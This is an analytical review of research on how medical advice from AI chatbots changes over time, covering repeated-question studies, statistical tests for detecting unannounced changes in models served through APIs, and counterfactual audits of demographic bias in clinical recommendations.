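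The presence or absence of a disclaimer doesn't show whether the advice is good. A reply can miss a heart attack or send the patient straight to hospital, with or without the words "I am not a doctor." Sharma and colleagues did not count suggestions to consult a doctor as disclaimers, because such suggestions don't describe the model's own limits. But these suggestions are closer to what monitoring for drift needs to track, and a model could have made more of them while dropping its disclaimers. On the images, models with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). This may be because newer models are both more accurate and less likely to give disclaimers, so the correlation doesn't show that companies removed disclaimers because the answers had improved.

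The older models' use of disclaimers is a better argument for concern. GPT-4 Turbo gave one for 34% of mammograms overall but for 52% of those in the category most suggestive of cancer, and across the models that read images, disclaimers were more common for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. A patient who got a disclaimer was therefore somewhat more likely to have a serious finding, and a model that never gives one no longer provides that weak signal. Sharma and colleagues also worry that people will mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved. That is plausible, but they didn't measure what users did. Rescoring the stored replies by the action they recommend would show whether the advice itself changed between generations.

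### The same question every day for 72 days

In *Large language models for tympanostomy patient education*, Bahethi, Lad and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI search the same long question every day from 1 August to 11 October 2025. The question was about ear tubes, which surgeons place in children's eardrums to drain fluid, and covered topics from the reasons for surgery to keeping water out of the ears afterwards. The researchers scored each answer on a 12-point checklist drawn from a 2022 US guideline.

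ChatGPT averaged 84.3% of the available points, and both Google products averaged more than 96%. ChatGPT's daily scores had a linear trend of −0.08 percentage points a day (P = 0.024), a drop of about 5.8 points over the study. The trends for Google's AI search (−0.04 points a day, P = 0.16) and Gemini (+0.04 points a day, P = 0.27) were not statistically significant, and Bahethi and colleagues describe both as stable.

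On a 12-point checklist, 5.8% is about 0.7 of a point, so a typical ChatGPT answer left out slightly more in October than in August. Bahethi and colleagues stress that the checklist records whether an answer covers a topic, not whether the information is correct. An update that shortened answers could therefore lower the score without adding errors, and an answer with invented complication rates could still get full marks.

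The statistical evidence is weak. The researchers tested three slopes, and a Bonferroni correction raises the P-value from 0.024 to 0.072. They don't report how many people scored the answers or whether the scorers knew the dates. A scorer who became slightly stricter over ten weeks could produce a slope of this size, although the same scorer would presumably have given the Google products lower scores too.

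The claim that the other two products were stable needs the same scrutiny. The published spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to +0.02 points a day for the slope of Google's AI search. This interval includes ChatGPT's slope of −0.08, so the data don't show that ChatGPT declined faster than Google's AI search. The evidence that ChatGPT declined faster than Gemini is stronger, because the difference between their slopes is about two and a half times its standard error.

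Asking once a day is a sensible way to look for a trend because it spreads the answers over many dates. But with only one answer a day, researchers can't distinguish ordinary randomness from changes between days, and all 72 answers respond to the same question about ear tubes.

The model behind ChatGPT may also have changed during the study. Bahethi and colleagues call the system "ChatGPT 4o", but on 7 August, the seventh day of the study, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). After complaints, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and it returned to the standard menu the week after the launch (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). Free users stayed on GPT-5, according to Entrepreneur. GPT-4o finally left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

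Bahethi and colleagues don't say whether they used a free or a paid account. With a free account, GPT-5 would have generated the answers on up to 66 of the 72 days, and the decline could have been a single drop rather than a gradual one. If ChatGPT's score had fallen by about 12.6 points on 7 August and otherwise stayed level, the fitted line would have had the same slope of −0.08 a day. Comparing the first six days with the rest would test this. With a paid account, the researchers could have selected GPT-4o for nearly the whole period, but the model could still have changed under the same name. For example, OpenAI's release notes for February 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that changed the style of its responses but not its name.

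The study gives some evidence that ChatGPT's answers on ear tubes became slightly less complete. It can't show whether any decline was gradual, though fitting a straight line assumes it was.

### Four studies with longer gaps

Other groups asked more questions on fewer dates. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 12 cases of thyroid nodules or early thyroid cancer and asked for the single best option. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) used 51 true-or-false and 51 multiple-choice questions based on European guidelines. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) used two practice papers for the UK medical licensing exam, with and without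 the answer options.

In the fourth study, the model read medical conversations but did not advise patients. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, gave GPT-4 transcripts of calls to heart patients. They asked it whether each patient had died, been hospitalized, had surgery or taken medication, and whether the speaker was the patient. They compared its answers with those of trained staff.

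| Study | System and dates | Cases | Replicates on each date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effraimidis and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, 11 months apart (April 2024, March 2025) | 12 | None reported | Answers matching guidelines rose from 8 to 10, 5 to 6 and 8 to 10 |
| Ozturk and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 on days 0, 15 and 180 (2024) | 102 | None reported | True-or-false: 92.2%, 92.2%, 98.0% correct; multiple-choice: 90.2%, 92.2%, 84.3% |
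| Baskaran and colleagues | ChatGPT set to GPT-4, 18 months apart (June 2023, December 2024) | 191 | None | Correct answers rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4 on three dates over 19 months (September 2023, January 2024, April 2025) | 321 recordings | None reported | Agreement with staff: 87.5%, 83.4%, 87.3% |

The clearest change in the table is GPT-4's improvement on the 191 UK exam questions without answer options, from 130 correct in 2023 to 156 in 2024. Baskaran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for this comparison, which can't be correct. Even if as many answers as possible had changed, with 61 going from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.01, and fewer changes would make it lower.

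With the answer options shown, the net gain was 11 questions (p = 0.027). That p-value fits 16 answers becoming right and 5 becoming wrong. The results by subject imply that all five newly wrong answers were in core medical knowledge and management (which covers the choice of treatment). Management had a net gain of only one question in this format, so a patient asking about treatment might have noticed little of the overall improvement. Without the options, however, management improved more than any other subject, from 51% to 74%.

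It's harder to say what improved, because ChatGPT could browse the web in both rounds and the papers and their answers are freely available online. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that it may have looked up some of the answers. The gain could therefore have come from ChatGPT getting better at finding the answers online rather than getting better at medicine.

The bowel disease results show no net change, with 93 of the 102 answers correct on both day 0 and day 180. True-or-false answers improved while multiple-choice answers got worse, which looks like drift in opposite directions. But in the steepest fall, among the multiple-choice questions after day 15, seven answers became wrong and three became right, and tossing ten fair coins gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. About six of the 51 multiple-choice answers had already flipped between right and wrong in the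 first 15 days, so many of the later flips may be ordinary instability.

ChatGPT changed its answer in four of the 12 thyroid cases, Gemini in seven and Copilot in five. Without replicates, we can't know how many answers would have changed if the questions had been repeated the same afternoon. The published breakdown also contains an error. It gives ChatGPT and Copilot three changes each towards the guidelines and two away from them, a net gain of one, but each chatbot's total rose by two.

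The thyroid study shows how much the direction of drift can depend on the standard used to measure it. Effraimidis and colleagues had also given the cases to 201 Greek endocrinologists, who often preferred more aggressive treatment than the guidelines recommend. For a 7 mm cancer confined to the thyroid, 47% would have removed the whole gland, whereas the guidelines favoured monitoring. On the first date, no chatbot matched the doctors' most popular answer in more than three of the 12 cases. A chatbot that moves closer to the guidelines may therefore move further from what a patient's own doctor will suggest.

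Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three dates. Agreement was 87.5% in September 2023 and 87.3% in April 2025, but it had fallen to 83.4% in between, a drop that comparing only the first and last dates would have missed. The kinds of error had also changed by the end. Sensitivity fell from 96.1% to 91.7% while specificity rose from 90.8% to 97.5%, so GPT-4 had become less likely to report that something had happened. In a triage chatbot, the same kind of change would mean fewer needless trips to hospital and more missed emergencies, with almost the same overall score.

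### How far the results can be combined

These studies make it very likely that medical answers from the major chatbots have changed over months, sometimes by several percentage points, but they don't show a general decline. GPT-4 did slightly worse on the US exam between March and June 2023 and better on the UK exam between June 2023 and December 2024. The formats and settings differed, so the two results can't be combined into one trend, but they are evidence against the idea that models simply get worse or better with age.

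These studies are also poor evidence on the size of drift, because so few of the researchers measured how much answers vary between runs even without drift. Sharma and colleagues collected three answers per question, which would let them measure this for each model. The best other example comes from a related field. A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested whether GPT-4 could sort scientific papers for geneticists and treated variation between runs and change over time as separate problems. Running the same test set repeatedly gave different results, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the amount of variation could differ from day to day.

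Model names make comparison harder still. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticises a review of mental health studies for pooling results under the label "GPT-4", which had covered several dated versions that behaved differently. Most of the original studies hadn't given test dates. The thyroid study has a similar problem. Its Gemini results compare version 1.0 Pro with version 2.5 Pro, so they follow one service across a change of model generation. For ChatGPT, it lists only GPT-3.5, even though OpenAI had brought GPT-4o to free users ten months before the second round. Zhang points to TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline under which researchers should report a model's name, version and snapshot date. Researchers often can't find out the version or snapshot date of a consumer chatbot, so the date of each answer is the most useful thing to record.

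The largest gap is that none of the studies reports whether advice to one group of patients changed more than advice to another. The thyroid study could not have done so, because all 12 patients were women aged 60 or 65. Bahethi and colleagues discuss the risks for families with little money or limited English, but they sent a single standard question that described no particular family. Sharma and colleagues broke their results down by topic, and Baskaran and colleagues by exam subject.

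## Tests for unannounced changes in the model being served

Many of the researchers who repeated medical questions over months could not tell whether the model had changed. A hospital that builds a chatbot on a company's model has the same problem, because its software only exchanges text with the provider's API. The weights, the server software and any hidden instructions stay on the provider's computers. Computer scientists have therefore developed tests for inferring changes from the outputs alone. Some of these tests are cheap enough to run every hour, but they react to any change in the model, whether or not it affects medical advice.

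### What a fixed model name promises

An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. A version-pinned endpoint should keep serving the same version until the customer chooses another. For its recent models, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and to give each new version a new ID. Some of its older short names instead point to whichever dated version is newest. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a similar name, "chat-latest", which points to the model that paying ChatGPT users get. OpenAI changed the model behind this name in August, October and November 2026.

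A company can update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, and such updates can affect API customers too. In May, OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In September, it fixed an image-processing bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three days after releasing them, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

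Pinned model versions also expire. OpenAI regularly retires older models, with advance notice, according to its *Deprecations* page. A hospital that buys access through a reseller must also trust the reseller to provide the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared resold models with the official ones on maths and science questions, and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 outputs both differed significantly from those of the official models.

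### Log-probability tracking, step by step

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the log probabilities (logprobs) that some APIs return with each word piece. The test has five steps:

1. Send a short, fixed prompt, such as the letter "x", and ask for a single word piece in reply.
2. Record the logprobs of the most probable word pieces. APIs that offer this feature usually list between 5 and 20.
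3. Repeat the request $N$ times on each date and average the logprobs of each word piece. The repeats are necessary because the server effects that can change answers even at temperature 0 also make logprobs fluctuate. If a word piece is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest logprob in that reply.
4. For each of the $m$ word pieces, take the absolute difference between the two dates' averages, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the mean of these differences:

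$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

5. Run a permutation test. Pool the replies from both dates, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and recalculate $S$. After many such splits, the p-value is the share that gave an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

Here is an invented example with four requests per date and two word pieces:

| Word piece | Logprobs in January | Mean | Logprobs in June | Mean | Difference |
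|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.51, −0.51, −0.52 | −0.51 | −0.55, −0.56, −0.56, −0.57 | −0.56 | 0.05 |
| "It" | −1.19, −1.19, −1.20, −1.22 | −1.20 | −1.10, −1.11, −1.11, −1.12 | −1.11 | 0.09 |

The statistic is $S = (0.05 + 0.09)/2 = 0.07$. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as large as 0.07, because any other division mixes January's replies with June's. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029.

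In this example, the probability of "Hello" fell from about 60% to 57%. Eight requests were enough to detect the fall because each reply includes the probability, with little noise. A tester who could see only the chosen word pieces would need about 4,200 replies per date for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The prompt "x" can help detect changes in a model that gives medical advice, even though it is unrelated to medicine. Retraining or compressing a model typically alters all its weights, so a change made for any purpose tends to affect replies to unrelated prompts too. Longer prompts improved detection only slightly.

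### Results on a benchmark and on live endpoints

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by retraining the models on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

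Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 (95% confidence interval 0.864 to 0.958). A test that compared accuracy on 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944), so the difference could be due to chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, one log-probability request an hour costs about $0.14 a year, while asking the algebra questions every hour costs $332 a year. All the methods had difficulty detecting light use of LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that adjusts a small add-on to the model.

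The team also sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

These are suspected changes because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

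The count probably leaves out many smaller changes, because the researchers flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They used this strict rule because hourly tests of a single unchanged endpoint at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 438 false alarms a year. An $S$ of 1.0 means the listed word pieces became more or less probable by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The shift in the example above was 0.07, far below this threshold.

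The rule also compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the 24 just before it. A model that changed in many small steps could therefore pass every comparison, even if the total change was large. To find slow drift, a tester would need to compare each day's replies with a fixed baseline or add up the evidence over time. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts as one possible improvement.

### Tests that need only the text

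Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not offer them. Other tests use the text of the replies.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares several answers to each of about 25 prompts from two sources. The sources can be a provider and a trusted copy of the model, or one provider on two dates. The test aligns the answers and counts matching characters. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, the model has probably changed. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In summer 2024, it flagged 11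 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

This kind of comparison is more useful for detecting slow changes when the baseline is fixed. Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with the same baseline until the accumulated evidence of a change passes a threshold. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version or a compressed model at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. The provider Parasail explained one of the alarms, confirming that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

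Simpler questions make testing cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because each model has its own favourites. A check takes 250 requests. For the four models they priced, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. But the experiments swapped whole models, including successive versions such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so they don't show whether the test would detect a light retraining. Changes to settings could also cause a false alarm when the model is the same.

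Another approach compares general features of the text, such as length or emotional tone. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets with two OpenAI models and mixed the models' output in different proportions. With 11,000 texts per sample, word counts revealed a difference of three percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time, but never a difference of two. The method also detected hidden instructions. Telling a Llama model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" made its book reviews less positive on average, and so did telling it to ignore the statement that it was the "brightest and happiest". A tester who knew how the prompt had changed therefore could not have predicted the direction of the effect. These tests could miss a chatbot's switch from "go today" to "go this week", because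 it may not alter length or tone.

For open models, a tester can compare the API's answers with those of a local copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses 100 ordinary user questions and gets one answer to each from the API and 100 answers to each from the local copy. It scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy, then ranks the API's answer to each question among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test reliably detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, but it missed most models compressed to 8-bit numbers. It can't check GPT or Claude models, because outsiders can't run a local copy of them.

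In the same study, model equality testing misleadingly flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, describe the cheapest sensitive test without logprobs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts where two word pieces are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the answer. At temperature 0, most prompts always give the same first word piece, but a tied prompt sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two stops appearing. Temperature 0 is therefore good for detecting that a model has changed, but poor for measuring how often it gives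 particular advice.

The method, B3IT, finds such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then samples five of them three times per check. If the two word pieces are exactly tied, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, but does so on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. On altered models like those in the earlier benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The team ran it daily for 23 days on 53 live endpoints and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

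| Test | What the tester needs | Requests per check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Logprobs from the API | 10 in the benchmark | Light LoRA retraining; changes that affect only later words |
| Model equality testing | Text, and earlier answers or a trusted copy | About 250 | Small changes in numerical precision |
| Stability Monitor | Text, and a baseline from the same endpoint | 800 | Small changes in settings, at first |
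| Choices from short lists | Text, and stored answers from a trusted endpoint | 250 | Possibly light retraining, which the study did not test |
| Text features | Text | Thousands | Changes that leave length and tone alone |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, and a local copy of the model | 100 | Most 8-bit compression |
| B3IT | Text at the lowest temperature, with the first word visible | 15 | Changes on endpoints without tied prompts or with hidden reasoning |

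Changes that affect only the later words of an answer could matter in medicine. A provider might shorten answers at busy times without changing how they begin, which could remove the advice on when to seek help. Some of the cheaper tests also can't be used on the newest models. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and always reasons before it answers, so B3IT is unlikely to work on it either.

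### From an alarm to a clinical re-test

These tests detect a change in the distribution of outputs to a few prompts, mostly unrelated to medicine. They cannot show whether medical advice has changed, or for whom. The size of the change is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared Llama endpoints on coding problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. An update that made emergency referrals rarer for older women with chest pain could produce the same alarm as one that left all triage advice unchanged.

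The absence of an alarm also does not guarantee that the advice is unchanged, because the same model can give different advice if the sources or instructions it receives change. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations that combine a model with software for clinical questions and a searchable index of medical sources. If someone replaced a guideline in such an index, the advice on that condition could change while the reply to "x" stayed the same. A hospital might also edit the hidden instructions in its system prompt. A tester who sends "x" directly to the provider would miss that edit, so it is better to send the test prompts through the finished product as well. Even then, the test would not detect a change in who is asking or how they describe their symptoms.

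Such a test is still useful as a trigger for a more thorough investigation, as Chauvin and colleagues propose. A logprob check costs almost nothing, while re-running a large panel of medical cases every hour would be expensive. Waiting for the provider to report a problem could take much longer. The B3IT paper notes that faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them.

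After an alarm, the hospital would first repeat the check to rule out a passing disturbance, then look at the provider's notices and its own recent edits. If the change persists, the hospital would run its fixed question panel on the deployed system at the usual settings and compare the advice rates for each patient group and topic with those from replicates stored before the alarm. The date of the alarm also helps distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline, which the 72-day study of ear-tube advice could not do.

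At the rate in the logprob field study, a hospital would run such a re-test a little less than once a year for each endpoint. Some endpoints are too unstable for this to work. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one open model at several providers in November 2025, almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker, raised none. On an endpoint like DeepInfra's, the hospital would have to re-test on a fixed schedule instead. It also needs some scheduled re-tests on stable endpoints, because changes in sources, instructions and patients may never set off an alarm.

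## Experiments that change only the patient's identity

A counterfactual audit keeps a clinical case fixed and changes one detail about the patient, such as race, sex or income. These audits compare advice across groups, but usually on a single date, unlike the studies that repeated medical questions over months.

### How the audit works

Young and Matthews used short emergency cases, including one of a probable kidney stone. In condensed form, two of its versions look like this:

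> A 38-year-old White man has had pain in his left side for three hours. It began suddenly, and he has vomited twice. He is pacing and grimacing. His pulse is 104, his blood pressure is 142/88, and there is blood in his urine.

> A 38-year-old Black man has had pain in his left side for three hours. It began suddenly, and he has vomited twice. He is pacing and grimacing. His pulse is 104, his blood pressure is 142/88, and there is blood in his urine.

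The prompt asks the model to rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and to choose between no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid and a strong one. A full audit has six steps:

1. Write cases that don't mention identity, and have clinicians confirm that the right answer is the same for every group.
2. Make one copy of each case per group, changing only the identity cue. The cue can be an explicit label, as above, or a name such as Jamal Washington.
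3. Put each copy to the model several times, at the settings that patients or clinicians get.
4. For each case, subtract the advice rate for a reference group from the rate for the comparison group. The result is the gap.
5. Average the gaps over the cases, and correct for the number of groups and outcomes tested.
6. Repeat some prompts unchanged to measure the instability floor, so that ordinary randomness doesn't pass for an effect of identity.

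Since the copies differ in nothing else, a gap too large to be chance must come from the identity cue. Hospital records can't isolate identity this way, because real patients of different races also differ in where they live, how they are insured and how ill they are when they arrive. The audit doesn't show whether a gap is wrong. A woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man doesn't, which is why the first step matters.

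### Two audits that seem to disagree

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published one of the largest identity audits. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further testing for those described as low-income. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, adds that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for cases labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The differences remained after correction for multiple statistical tests.

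The review reports that LGBTQIA+ subgroups in this audit got recommendations for mental health assessments six to seven times as often as other groups. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) instead reports that they got them six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. The second version is more plausible. An earlier preprint of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), reported that GPT-4o recommended these assessments 73% more often for homeless patients than for the same patients with no stated identity, a large effect but far less than sixfold. A comparison with clinical need also combines the effect of identity with any tendency to recommend too many assessments for everyone.

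In the preprint, which used 500 cases, all nine models showed significant differences between patient identities on mental health assessment, but only two did on whether the case was urgent. Across all the models, a label such as Black, homeless or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Young and Matthews found much less. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. All the configurations answered six cases the researchers had prepared, and 17 of the configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set of pain cases written by a clinician. Of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man, 25 had a p-value below 0.05 before correction for multiple comparisons, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant when the correction covered only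 comparisons within the same configuration, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered an opioid more often.

The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings and weaker for opioids. On the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out differences in pain rating larger than about a quarter of a point. For the decision to offer an opioid, the data ruled out only differences larger than 16 percentage points, so some of these models could easily have a gap of five points.

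Differences in the groups tested probably explain much of the disagreement. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, whereas many of the clearest effects in Omar's audit involved homelessness, sexuality, gender identity and income. For Black patients, the group that both audits covered, the differences that remained after correction were all towards more care.

Sample size probably explains much of the rest. An audit with more than a million answers can detect a gap of two points, but an audit that asks 50 cases three times each would usually miss it. Correcting for multiple tests matters less, because Omar's main results also remained significant after correction.

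The choice of task can't be the whole explanation, because Omar's group also audited pain management. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, ten models answered 34 versions of 1,000 acute-pain cases. The models often recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, but recommended fewer for low-income and unemployed patients.

Newer models may well be less biased than those of 2024. But Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports no differences by race or sex in opioid advice from GPT-4 and Gemini, which are older than most of the models Young and Matthews tested. The type of cue doesn't explain much either, since Young and Matthews found no clear disadvantage for minority patients with either labels or names.

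### How the test shapes the gap

Small choices in test design can create or remove a gap. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. The models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, so identity could hardly affect the rating. The researchers then replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

Names caused a different problem. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names that Young and Matthews used. On average, the other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. A tester who had used only Greg Baker could have reported the effect of that name as racial bias.

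The answer options offered to a model can affect its advice more than the patient's identity does. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on ten Q-Pain cases of pain after surgery, each written with eight patient identities. When the model had to choose between a one-week and a four-week supply of opioids, it chose one week for all 80 patients. When the researchers added a two-week option and "none of the above", it chose one week for 67.5% of them. It moved 40% of White patients to a longer supply and 30% of patients in each of the other three groups, but with 20 patients per group that is a difference of two answers. If a hospital added options like these to a form, about a third of the model's recommendations could change even though the model stayed the same.

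One of the eight setups Roy and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 without access to guidelines, did give different doses to different groups once the cases included risk factors such as a psychiatric history. The effect was small, and up to a quarter of its replies contained no readable dose. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so they could not measure the instability floor.

Borderline cases can produce far larger gaps between patient groups than clear ones, so a panel made up only of textbook cases may not reveal them. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten model configurations 1,152 short cases. The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly every textbook case of it, whatever the patient's identity. In ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latino patients and 24.8% of White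 patients. They also diagnosed anorexia less often in women (17.5%) than in men (29.8%), the reverse of the stereotype the researchers had described in human clinicians.

The race result changes when the sexes are separated. None of the 720 answers about White women was depression, so about half of the answers about White men must have been. Black men had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White men had, so the higher overall rate for Black patients comes entirely from women. It is surprising that models from five families never diagnosed depression in White women. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical for every identity, but the published cases are worth checking independently for wording that varied with identity.

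Identity effects can also favour groups that people often discriminate against. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, varied the doctor's identity instead of the patient's. Seven models repeatedly chose among five invented doctors whose ratings, fees and names varied at random. Female names raised the chance of a recommendation by 2.5 percentage points. Hispanic, South Asian and Black names raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with White names. Names within the same group also had different effects, so these averages depend partly on which names were tested. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of the reasons they gave, so reading their explanations would not have revealed these effects.

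Gaps can also appear in how advice is written. In *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025), Llama 3 8B wrote advice for intersex patients at a reading level about two school grades higher than its advice for men and women. A monitor that recorded only the recommended action would not detect this.

### Changing the model can move everyone

In Young and Matthews's audit, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the reference patient, a White man, ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations, even though the Q-Pain cases were the same. The largest gap between identities in high-dose recommendations was about ten percentage points. This is the audit's most important result for drift, because it shows that replacing one model with another can change everyone's care far more than identity does.

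The two extremes are small models from different companies, and few hospitals would swap one for the other. But much more ordinary changes also had large effects:

| Change | High dose before | High dose after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B moves from a compressed local copy to a provider's 16-bit copy | 6% | 31% |
| gpt-oss 120B goes from low to high reasoning effort | 36% | 16% |
| GLM-4.6 has reasoning switched on | 46% | 33% |
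| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has reasoning switched on | 11% | 8% |

All of these figures are for the White male reference patient with his race and sex stated. The server software and prompt template also differed in the Gemma comparison, so compression may not be the cause. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean worse care, although the clinician who wrote the cases gave the low dose as the answer to all 50.

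After the Gemma switch, high-dose recommendations rose from 6% to 31%, but pain ratings stayed almost the same and no identity gap changed detectably. A monitor that tracked only the gaps, or only the pain ratings, would have missed the rise. The change in the overall rate is also much easier to detect than a change in the gaps. About 34 independent answers before the switch and 34 after are enough to detect a rise of this size with 80% power. An audit therefore needs to report the advice rate for each group as well as the gaps between them.

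### Measuring a change in the gap

To turn an identity audit into a test for drift, the tester runs the same copies on two dates and compares the gaps. Let $p_{A,1}$ and $p_{B,1}$ be the advice rates for groups A and B on the first date, and $p_{A,2}$ and $p_{B,2}$ the rates on the second. The change in the gap is

$$\Delta = (p_{B,2} - p_{A,2}) - (p_{B,1} - p_{A,1}).$$

Suppose that a tester writes chest-pain stories in male and female versions, and that a chatbot advises emergency care for 90% of both in January. Several different changes could follow by June:

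| | Men | Women | Gap (points) | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90% | 90% | 0 | |
| June, both rates fall | 87% | 87% | 0 | 0 |
| June, only the women's rate falls | 90% | 87% | −3 | −3 |
| June, the rates move apart | 91.5% | 88.5% | −3 | −3 |

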